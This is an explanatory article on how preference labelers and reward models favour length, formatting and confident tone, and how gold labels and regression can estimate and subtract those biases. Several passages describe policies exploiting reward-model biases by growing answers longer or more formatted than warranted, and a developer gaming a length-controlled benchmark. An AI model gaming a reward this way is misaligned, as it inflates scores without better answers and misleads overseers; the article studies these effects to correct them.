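# Regression correction of labeler biases toward length, formatting and confident tone

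## What is a feature-dependent labeler bias, and what is a gold label?

Developers compare and train AI language models using judgments about which of two answers is better. The labeler who makes these judgments is either a person or another AI model. Labelers tend to favor longer, more heavily formatted and more confident-sounding answers more than their content deserves. When this bias depends on something measurable, such as the number of words, developers can estimate it with a regression and subtract it.

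Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. One answer says about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is only a third of that at sea level. The other answer is four hundred words long and has three headings. It explains air pressure correctly, then confidently makes two false claims, that the water boils at 85 °C and that food cooks faster as a result. A labeler who has a minute to compare the answers, and no reason to look anything up, may well choose the long one.

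Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, observed crowdworkers making this kind of mistake. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer in a more or a less assertive tone, asked crowdworkers to mark the errors, and then carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers.

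### From choices to a score

A labeler's choice records which answer the labeler preferred, but not why. According to *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), this omission can let labelers' undesirable tendencies pass unnoticed into a reward model, which is trained on many such choices to give any single answer a numerical score.

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by who beat whom. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend on the difference between their scores r:

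P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the quantity to minimize for each pair as −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Because this depends only on the difference between the scores, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

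*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts a public arena, where 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, with reward modeling, where a given answer typically appears in only one. A single win or loss gives very little information about an answer, so the reward model has to estimate the score from properties that the answer shares with others. In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of these properties, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers. Measurable properties of this kind, such as length, the number of lists or how confident the answer sounds, are called features. If long answers win more often than short ones, length gets a positive weight, whatever the reason they won.

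### Training and selecting on the score

The policy is the language model that developers train to produce answers that score well. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers to which the reward model gives high scores. Left alone, this can carry the policy into kinds of text that no labeler ever judged, so developers usually add a KL penalty: a cost, with strength β, for moving the policy's distribution of answers away from that of its starting model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of that distance.) Lambert derives the policy that does best under the combined objective. For a prompt x and an answer y,

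π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. So does any mistake in the score. With β = 0.5, an undeserved bonus of 1 makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely, relative to an equally good answer without the bonus.

Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without further training of the policy. The standard formula for its KL distance from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

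Both methods exert optimization pressure, which means they favor whatever raises the score, whether or not the higher score is deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequences in a synthetic setting. They treated one large reward model's scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and optimized against the smaller ones. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger variant of the experiment, with up to 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the useful amount of optimization, measured as KL distance, grows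 only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### Random error and error that follows a feature

It helps to write the score that a labeler implicitly gives an answer as a sum:

s = q + b(f) + ε

Here q is the answer's true quality, f is a feature's value, b(f) is the labeler bias, meaning the part of the labeler's error that changes systematically with that feature, and ε is random noise. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, write a trained reward model's score in nearly the same way, as an underlying reward plus a bias that depends only on one measurable characteristic. A correction can include only the features somebody has thought to measure. A bias is called named if its feature is in the correction and unnamed otherwise.

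If, for illustration, the short answer in the Everest pair is better by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, random error alone would make the long answer win 27% of the time. An undeserved bonus of 1.5 for its length and tone raises that to 62%. If 10,000 labelers with this bias judge the pair, the observed share will almost certainly land within two points of 62%. More labels narrow the margin of error but don't move the estimate toward 27%.

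The Bradley–Terry model has no term for such a bonus. Sun and colleagues spell out the assumptions that lead to its formula: annotators add a personal error to the value of each answer, and the difference between the two errors is drawn independently from the same logistic distribution for every pair. These assumptions treat all error as noise. A preference for longer answers violates them because the average difference between the errors then depends on how much longer one answer is.

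Noise on its own does little harm if there are enough labels. In one experimental condition, Aouad and colleagues drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% of them differed from the true ranking. Performance still grew with the amount of data in the same pattern, though the fit was slightly looser, and they suggest that more samples are needed for the noise to average out. This design made the errors independent, and they fell mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label does the least harm.

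*ABC-Align* (2026) compares random noise with bias in a synthetic setup where the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. Simulated annotators use the true weights, but their judgments include random noise. An AI teacher has no added noise, but its weights are shifted from the true ones by a fixed amount in one direction. A reward model fitted to more and more annotator labels approaches the true weights, while one fitted to the teacher's labels approaches the shifted weights, no matter how many labels are used.

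Many labels can share an error that no feature of the answers explains, and such errors average out slowly or not at all. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically. It draws on earlier research that often found patterns in the disagreement between annotators.

Optimizing for a reward model's score exploits noise as well as bias. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality q plus independent noise ε. Among answers selected for high scores, the real share of the apparent gain is Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(ε)), so if the two variances are equal, only half the gain is real. But if quality is normally distributed and the noise is normal or tightly bounded, true quality still rises with the score, so this noise alone cannot produce the fall they observed.

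In a single round of best-of-n selection, labeler error that depends on a feature such as length behaves much like noise, in that some answers are selected because they are long. Under training, however, longer answers get a higher reward on every prompt, so the policy can learn to write at length as a general habit. Its answers can also grow longer than any the labelers saw, to the point where extra words make them worse but still raise the reward model's score.

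### Credit that a feature deserves

Some of the preference for long or formatted answers is justified. A question about filing taxes in two countries needs a longer answer than one about boiling water, and a recipe is easier to follow as a list. Hosking and colleagues found both justified and unjustified effects of style in the same data. By their own careful labels, answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors, but the crowdworkers' marks did not reflect this. Answers in a cautious tone also contained fewer errors, seemingly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet the crowdworkers marked more errors in them than in ordinary answers.

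This makes the labelers' scores ambiguous. Suppose each extra hundred words adds an amount *a* to true quality and an amount *c* to the labeler's error. A regression of the labeler's scores on length finds the sum, *a* + *c*. Subtracting the whole sum overcorrects, because long answers lose credit they earned. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the true difference in quality between two answers is zero on average, whatever their lengths, which amounts to setting *a* to zero. That assumption may be tolerable for some collections of answers, but ordinary labels cannot test it, however many there are. Separating *a* from *c* requires a second measurement of quality that does not share the labeler's error.

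### Where gold labels come from

A gold label is a judgment verified by a slower, more reliable procedure and treated as the truth when estimating the errors in cheaper labels. For example, an expert with time and sources can look up the boiling point of water on Everest. Some tasks can be checked automatically. Lambert's examples include math problems with a known answer and instructions such as starting every sentence with the letter g. Other questions are answered later, such as when a forecast comes true or a piece of software fails in use.

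Cost limits how many gold labels a project can collect. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human preference label costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those prices, $10,000 buys a million AI labels or at most ten thousand human ones. Gold labels from people cost more than these ordinary human judgments because they need extra time, several annotators or both. Regression correction therefore uses many cheap labels and a small gold set.

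Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. That is a reason to put human effort into the gold set, but not every human label is gold, because human labelers can also be biased, as the crowdworkers who trusted assertive answers were.

Gold labels also contain errors. Hosking and colleagues describe their expert labels as a useful estimate of the true error rates, but not a strictly unbiased one. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on long research reports, annotators agreed on only 63% of cases at first and about 85% after discussion, and the researchers discarded the cases that stayed unresolved. Those labels began as scores from AI judges, which people then verified, so some of the AI judges' preferences may remain.

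Discarding hard cases also loses useful information. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether AI models apply a user's stored preferences only where they fit, had three annotators judge each case and kept only the unanimous ones. The discarded cases included distinctive formatting styles that some annotators might find readable and others out of place. Discarding them is reasonable for a benchmark, but anyone who used the remaining cases to estimate a bias toward formatting would be missing the ones where opinions about formatting diverge.

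Cheaper substitutes for human gold labels can contain part of the bias they are meant to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) pooled the verdicts of three AI models into "gold" judgments and compared them with human ones on 100 pairs of answers from two language models. The pooled verdicts gave the larger model a win rate of 66%, and people gave it 63%, but the two agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. Disagreements that nearly cancel may not matter for ranking two models, but they will distort an estimate of length bias if the pooled verdict leans toward the longer answer when it differs from the human one. The correction will then leave part of the bias in place. Random errors in a gold set only make the estimate less precise.

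### Golden questions

Companies that pay for labels also plant "golden questions", which have known answers, among the ordinary tasks to check whether annotators are making an effort. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe one form of that effort as a number θ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. At θ = 1 the annotator is fully committed, and at θ = 0 the choice is a coin toss. The company estimates θ from the golden questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a test. A low θ makes choices more random but does not tilt them toward long answers.

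Liu and colleagues want golden questions to have near-certain answers and to look like the rest of the work, so they pick the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. In an experiment with 90 annotators, those who answered all of these questions correctly also did better on the other items than annotators who missed any, and the gap was wider than with planted instructions such as "Please select the first option".

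The same selection makes golden questions a poor sample for measuring bias. A bonus for length seldom changes the choice when one answer is plainly better. A reward model that favors length will also tend to be most confident about pairs in which the better answer is also longer. An annotator could therefore pass every golden question and still pick the four-hundred-word answer about Everest.

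## How strongly do labelers favour length, formatting and confident tone?

Researchers have measured these preferences many times, but usually without gold labels, so they could show that labelers like long answers but not that labelers are wrong to like them. Two of the studies had an independent check on the labelers. Hosking and colleagues checked a sample of answers themselves, and Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted errors in the answers.

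### Length

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two AI models and vote for the better answer. In about 50,000 of these votes, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. In about 170,000 judgments by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) concluded from these figures in *From Lists to Emojis* that GPT-4 has the stronger preference for length, but the two sets aren't really comparable. GPT-4's judgments come from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4's own. Whenever GPT-4's answer wins, its writing habits are counted as the judge's preferences.

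Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had people and GPT-4 judge the same answers. GPT-4 wrote the answers to AlpacaEval's prompts in three versions: ordinary, concise and detailed. The concise answers beat the ordinary ones 11% of the time when people judged and 16% when GPT-4 did. The detailed answers beat the ordinary ones 62% of the time with human judges and 66% with GPT-4. On this evidence, people like detail nearly as much as GPT-4 does and dislike brevity slightly more. Ten common reward models also scored the answers, and all ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest.

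Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem, and then fell. A correction that subtracts the same amount for every extra word may therefore fit long responses poorly.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of how length affects training. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, labelled by people. Stack contains answers to technical questions, labelled by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which hidden prompts produced one good and one bad answer. On all three datasets, the answers grew longer and the reward rose.

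To see how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared rewards only within a bucket:

gain at equal length = Σₖ wₖ · (mean reward after − mean reward before, in bucket k)

Here wₖ is the share of all answers in bucket k. Dividing this by the total gain gives the share of the gain that longer answers do not account for.

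| Data | Mean tokens, before → after | Share of gain at equal length | Win rate over starting model, learned reward | Win rate over starting model, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2.0% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53.4% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27.2% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks because training more than doubled the length of the answers, so few buckets held many answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The high figure for Stack probably also comes from the setup, because those answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

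For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length, R = 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest at a target length L. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as those trained on a learned reward. AI models simulating human annotators judged the comparisons and may favor length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the formula did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target, which would mean that some of the gain that came with length was a real improvement.

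They also traced the source of the reward models' preference for length. WebGPT's labels favoured longer answers only slightly, since always choosing the longer answer would reproduce just 56% of them. But the reward model favoured length strongly, with an average correlation of 0.72 between score and length among eight answers to the same prompt. For most training pairs, it never learned to predict the choice with any confidence, and where it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer.

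Rebalancing the labels did not reliably help. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The result looked good only on Stack, where the policy trained on balanced data wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and the simulated annotators preferred its answers to those from standard training 57% of the time.

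Later results suggest that length explains less of the improvement than the WebGPT figure implies. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open language model, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO made the answers roughly 40% longer and raised AlpacaEval win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points. Against reference answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points, or 68% to 84% as large.

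The lengths were only loosely matched. The references came in steps of 200 words, so an answer of 210 words and one of 390 would be compared with the same kind of reference, and the smaller figures still include some of the advantage of length. The studies also used different measures, with Singhal and colleagues using a reward model's score and Hu and colleagues using a judge's choices. The TÜLU results don't refute the earlier ones, but they make it unlikely that length generally accounts for nearly all of the gain.

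### Formatting

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often preferred and rejected answers contained bold text, lists and four other features. These counts don't isolate the effect of formatting, because a model that writes good answers may also use more bold text. So for each feature, they made 200 pairs that differed only in that feature, by removing it from answers that contained it, and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between the two versions. A judge with no preference about the feature would choose each version half of the time.

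| Feature | People, Chatbot Arena: preferred / rejected answers with the feature | GPT-4, AlpacaEval: preferred / rejected answers with the feature | GPT-4 Turbo, edited pairs: wins for the version with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% | 89.5% |
| Lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% | 75.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 80.5% |
| Emojis | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% | 86.8% |
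| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 87.3% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 88.8% |

The edited pairs show a far stronger preference than the counts do. GPT-4's counts for exclamation marks and affirmative tone look no more lopsided than people's, yet GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with the feature at least 80% of the time when nothing else differed. Zhang and colleagues did not show the edited pairs to people, so there is no equally clean figure for human labelers. Some of the 76% preference for lists may be justified, but that is harder to argue for emojis.

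Trained reward models have different biases from GPT-4 and from each other. On the same pairs, ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of an answer separately, chose the version with bold text 98% of the time, the version with lists about half the time and the version with links only 27% of the time. Another reward model, FsfairX, chose the version with emojis 15% of the time. A correction fitted to one labeler can therefore have the wrong size, or even the wrong sign, for another.

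Other researchers trained FsfairX's successor, OffsetBias, on extra data to counter several biases, but not formatting bias. It had a weaker preference than FsfairX for bold text (77.5% against 95.5%) but a stronger one for lists (84% against 68.5%).

Very little biased data is enough to give a reward model a preference for formatting. Zhang and colleagues started from 71,600 preference pairs, removed those that contained the feature being tested (lists or bold text) and trained a reward model on the rest. On the edited pairs, this model chose lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5%. They then mixed in some pairs that differed only in the feature and always labeled the formatted version as better. When these made up 0.14% of the data, or about a hundred pairs at most, the model chose lists 71.5% of the time. At 0.7%, it chose them 77.5% of the time. Bold text took slightly more data, with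 the model choosing it 61% of the time at 0.14% and 88% at 0.7%. These pairs are probably so effective because formatting is the only difference the reward model can learn from.

Policies trained with these reward models pick up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues used four of the reward models to rank answers from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and trained it with DPO on the best and worst answer to each prompt. All four resulting policies used bold text and lists more often than before. This happened even when the reward model's training data contained no deliberately biased pairs, so leaving those pairs out was not enough to prevent the increase.

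Developers have since replaced most of the AI labelers in these experiments, and the direction of a preference is more likely to carry over to current judges than its size. The general problem remained in 2026, when *Style Wins, Substance Loses* introduced a benchmark that presents the same scientific idea in different styles and has AI judges score each version. The scores depended partly on the writing style.

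### Confident tone

A preference for confident answers can do harm because those answers may be less accurate. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the tone of answers and asked crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The crowdworkers marked factual errors in 7.1% of the cautious answers, 4.3% of the ordinary ones and 2.2% of the assertive ones. The researchers, who labelled the answers carefully themselves, found errors in 12.5%, 20.3% and 24.6% respectively.

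These figures exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common. The careful labels cover about 60 answers per instruction if the researchers spread them evenly, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could partly be chance. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to be chance. The crowdworkers also missed answers that misrepresented the user's request, again mostly among the assertive answers, where they marked 2.6% and the researchers marked 19.3%.

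Separate groups of crowdworkers rated each answer's assertiveness and its overall quality, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that an assertive tone raises quality ratings, because better answers may simply sound more assertive. In a related set of ratings, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal did, so labelers may favour an assertive answer even when it contains false claims.

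The effect of these preferences on trained models is less certain. At the same quality rating, Llama 2 13B sounded more assertive than Command 52B. Meta trained Llama 2 by reinforcement learning on human preferences, while Cohere trained Command on preference scores by a different method. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how reward models respond to confidence stated as a number. The study took pairs from RewardBench, a test set that marks one answer in each pair as better, and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even if RewardBench marked that answer as worse. When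 the worse answer in a pair got the high score and the better one got the low score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

The numbers were random and contained no information about the answers, so preferring high confidence on a bad answer is plainly an error. However, the experiment doesn't cover human labelers, and a line with a number at the end is not the same as a confident tone. As expected, Leng and colleagues found that models trained on preferences mostly gave themselves high confidence scores on multiple-choice questions, while the same models before this training used more of the scale.

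High confidence should raise the score of a correct answer and lower the score of a wrong one, so a fixed deduction for confidence can't suit both. Leng and colleagues instead fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on the preferred answer of each pair and low confidence on the rejected one. They then used it to train a Llama 3 8B policy, which they tested on grade-school math problems. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 6.4 percentage points smaller than with ordinary training, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher. A regression could imitate this only if it let the effect of confidence depend on whether the answer is right, which again requires someone to know the right answer.

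### How much of the preference is error?

Hu and colleagues offer a way to divide up the preference for length. They write the quality that a labeler e sees in an answer z to a prompt x as

Qₑ(z|x) ∝ Dₑ(z|x) + Hₑ(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the labeler accepts the answer. It depends on qualities such as consistency and lack of toxicity, not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy (roughly, how unpredictable the text is given the prompt). Longer answers usually have higher H.

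In the most telling experiment, pasting an answer three times tripled its length but added no information, and GPT-4 preferred the original. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost to ordinary answers with a similar information mass. When Hu and colleagues asked for more detail without asking for anything undesirable, information mass and the win rate rose together. Much of what looks like a preference for length is therefore a preference for content.

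That doesn't make the preference correct. Both D and H describe what a particular labeler values, and entropy doesn't depend on whether a claim is true. In the Everest example, the two false claims add to the long answer's information mass just as true ones would. The decomposition separates padding from content, but it can't separate true content from false without gold labels, which Hu and colleagues didn't have.

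Hu and colleagues had human judgments at matched lengths. In these, the concise answers won 30% of the time against references in the same 200-word range, compared with 11% against the ordinary references. Win rates based on GPT-4's judgments were within about one percentage point of the human ones in each of three such comparisons. Hu and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that matching lengths works, but it would also occur if people and GPT-4 were misled in the same way.

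They are more critical of the length-controlled win rate, which uses regression to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Its estimate for the concise answers was 35%. The human figure to compare this with is the 30% at equal length, rather than the much lower 11% that people gave the concise answers.

Wu and Aji come closest to measuring how labelers weigh length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, and corrected GPT-4's output by hand where necessary. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained deliberate factual or language errors. For example, one answer about stress with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Crowdworkers, GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, compared the versions in pairs, and 20 experts compared a sample of 200 pairs.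 Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 100-point lead means an expected score of 64%, with ties counting as half a win.

| Labeler | Correct, 100 words | Correct, 50 words | Several major errors, 100 words | Points lost by halving length | Points lost by major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 1091 | 970 | 1025 | 121 | 66 |
| Experts | 1162 | 1029 | 892 | 133 | 270 |
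| GPT-4 | 1482 | 1096 | 861 | 386 | 621 |
| Claude-1 | 1320 | 1052 | 979 | 268 | 341 |

Halving a correct answer lowered its rating from crowdworkers by nearly twice as many points as filling it with major errors. Unlike the experts and both AI judges, the crowdworkers therefore rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. Both AI judges still rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones (1206 against 1096 for GPT-4), while the experts rated the two about equally. The expert ratings are rough because some versions appeared in as few as 28 comparisons.

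A 50-word answer leaves things out, and the prompt for the AI judges listed level of detail among the criteria, so the points lost by halving length are not all due to judging error. Wu and Aji also read GPT-4's explanations and found some that pointed out the factual errors even though GPT-4 chose the longer answer. In those cases, it gave detail too much weight relative to accuracy. The choice is wrong under a gold label whether or not the labeler noticed the errors, but better fact-checking would only help labelers who had missed them.

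GPT-4 did much better when Wu and Aji asked it about accuracy alone. Halving the length of a correct answer then lowered its rating by 42 points, while major errors lowered it by 406. GPT-4 now ranked the short correct answer above a long one with a single minor error. The same change did not help the crowdworkers, who rated short correct answers 963 and short answers with several major errors 955.

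## How do gold labels let one estimate a named bias and subtract it?

Gold labels let one subtract true quality from labelers' scores before regressing them on length, so the estimated length bias doesn't include credit that longer answers deserve. If s is a labeler's score for an answer and g is the gold label on the same scale, quality cancels in s − g, leaving the labeler's error minus any error in the gold label. The procedure has six steps.

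1. Draw a random sample of the answers that labelers have already scored.
2. Obtain a gold label for each answer in the sample, from people or tests with no access to the labelers' scores.
3. Compute the error e = s − g for each sampled answer.
4. On most of the sample, regress the error on the chosen features: e = b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + u. Here b₀ is the labeler's general generosity, b₁ is the error that comes with one more unit of feature f₁, and u is the part of the error that the features don't explain.
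5. Subtract the fitted error, b₀ + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + …, from every labeler score, including those of answers without a gold label.
6. Compare the corrected scores with the gold labels that step 4 left out. The average squared error should be smaller than before, and the remaining error should no longer rise or fall with any of the features.

A developer with 100,000 scored answers and gold labels for 400 of them (0.4%) can use those labels to correct all 100,000 scores. Medical statisticians use the same design. *mecor* (2021), which describes a software package for correcting measurement error, calls it an internal validation study, in which everyone has the error-prone measurement and a random subset also has the true one.

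### A worked example

Suppose that quality q, length L and confidence C each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.3 between L and C, and quality is unrelated to either. The gold labels equal q exactly, and the labeler's scores follow

s = q + 0.8L + 0.5C

The error is therefore 0.8L + 0.5C. A developer who has thought of length but not of confidence regresses the error on L alone. Answers that are one standard deviation longer gain 0.8 for their length, but they are also 0.3 standard deviations less confident on average, which costs them 0.15. The regression finds the net effect:

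0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.65

With 400 gold labels, the standard error is about 0.024, so the estimate will almost always fall between 0.60 and 0.70. Regressing the error on both L and C recovers the coefficients 0.8 and 0.5.

Statisticians call the gap between 0.65 and 0.8 omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a feature, the coefficient of an included feature absorbs the omitted feature's effect, multiplied by how much the omitted feature changes per unit of the included one. More data doesn't remove this bias, since with 40,000 gold labels the standard error would be 0.0024 but the estimate would still be 0.65. Leaving out a feature causes no bias if it doesn't affect the labeler or is unrelated to the included features.

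The two answers about boiling water on Everest show the effect on a single comparison. Suppose the short answer has a quality of 1, is one standard deviation shorter than average and sounds as confident as the average answer. The long answer has a quality of 0, is two standard deviations longer than average and sounds one standard deviation more confident than average.

| | Short answer | Long answer |
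|---|---|---|
| True quality | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Labeler's score | 0.20 | 2.10 |
| After subtracting 0.65L | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| After subtracting 0.8L + 0.5C | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Correcting for length alone turns a clear win for the wrong answer into a near tie. Across all answers, it reduces the average squared error from 0.65 to 0.23, and no other multiple of L would reduce it further. But the multiple used, which is also 0.65, depends on how length and confidence are correlated in this sample. If a new model's long answers sound as confident as its short ones, subtracting the same multiple leaves an undeserved bonus of 0.15 for each standard deviation of length.

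The length correction also increases the average bonus for confidence. In the original scores, answers one standard deviation more confident got only 0.26 more than they deserved, because they also tended to be shorter and lost points for that. After the correction they get 0.46 more, which matters once a policy trains on these scores. The remaining error is unrelated to length, so a developer who carried out step 6 for length only would miss it.

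### When longer answers are better

Now suppose quality has a correlation of 0.3 with length, with everything else unchanged. Regressing the labeler's raw score on length, without gold labels, gives 0.3 + 0.65 = 0.95. This estimate can be very precise because it can use all 100,000 of the labeler's scores, but subtracting it removes 0.3 of deserved credit for every standard deviation of length. Answers two standard deviations longer than average are better by 0.6 on average, but their corrected scores are on average no higher than those of other answers. Regressing the error on length still gives 0.65, because subtracting the gold label from the raw score removes quality.

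This overcorrection removes most of the benefit. The labeler's original scores have a correlation of 0.85 with true quality. Subtracting 0.95L raises it only to 0.86, while subtracting 0.65L raises it to 0.91. Regressing the raw score on confidence as well as length raises the correlation to 0.95, but the correction is still too large because the coefficients are about 1.13 for length and 0.60 for confidence, while the true biases are 0.8 and 0.5. Regressing the error on both features gives the true biases, and subtracting them leaves exactly the true quality.

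Many published corrections work on the raw score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write their basic form as

R′(x, y) = R(x, y) − gᵢ · φᵢ(x, y)

where φᵢ is the feature and gᵢ is its coefficient in a regression of the reward R itself on the features. (Their g is a coefficient, not a gold label.) They distinguish two origins of overcorrection. The correction may simply be too large, which a smaller multiplier can repair. Or it may remove an informative part of the feature, which a smaller multiplier generally can't repair. In the worked example a multiplier of 0.65 would do, although nobody could know that without gold labels. If length is worth a lot in answers about taxes and nothing in answers about boiling water, no single multiplier suits both. Lamparth and colleagues note that splitting one feature into a deserved and an undeserved part takes gold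 labels, experiments that change the feature, or strong assumptions about what stays constant between datasets.

A developer can also exploit a regression fitted without gold labels. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits one to an AI judge's choices and then removes the length term. Dubois and colleagues foresaw that a developer could deliberately shorten their model's bad answers. Low scores would then coincide with short answers, so the regression would attribute the low scores to length and the correction would restore the lost points. They added a mild penalty on the length coefficient so that the regression attributes poor performance to the model first.

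The error regression can also count quality as bias if the labeler's scores and the gold labels are on different scales. Suppose the labeler exaggerates differences, so that an answer better by 1 scores 1.5 higher. Half of the quality then stays in s − g, and the correlation of 0.3 raises the estimated length bias from 0.65 to 0.80. Regressing the labeler's score on the gold label and the features together allows for a different scale, but random errors in the gold labels then distort the estimates.

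### Predicting the gold label

Epidemiologists usually run the regression in the other direction, and most work on AI judges has followed them. In their method, called regression calibration, they take the smaller sample with accurate measurements and regress the accurate measurement on the error-prone one and other known characteristics. They then replace everyone's error-prone measurement with the prediction. For answers, this means predicting g from s and the features.

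Boe, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses*, illustrate the method with a study of whether potassium intake is associated with lower blood pressure among 16,415 Hispanic and Latino adults in the United States. Participants reported what they had eaten, and a subgroup also gave 24-hour urine samples, which let the researchers estimate potassium intake more reliably. Boe and colleagues stress that the final analysis and the calibration should normally include the same characteristics. When both included dietary supplement use, a 20% higher potassium intake was associated with 24% lower odds of high blood pressure. When only the calibration included it, the odds were 10% lower and the association was no longer statistically significant.

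The equivalent mistake with AI answers is to calibrate on length and then use the scores to compare models that also differ in tone. In the worked example, a model whose answers are average in length but one standard deviation more confident still scores 0.5 too high after the length correction. Developers comparing models should let the calibration differ by model, or at least test whether it differs.

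Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used gold labels to calibrate a cheap AI judge. Five language model setups answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored all the answers. Scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, served as gold labels. Landesberg and Narayan first fitted a smooth curve that predicts GPT-5's score from the cheap score and the answer's length. They then ranked the answers by this prediction and fitted a second curve from rank to GPT-5's score. The second curve never falls, and it preserves the average score.

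| Method | Pairs of models in the right order | Typical error in a model's average score (0–1 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated judge | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Calibrated on the judge's score | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Calibrated on the judge's score and length | 94.4% | 0.026 |

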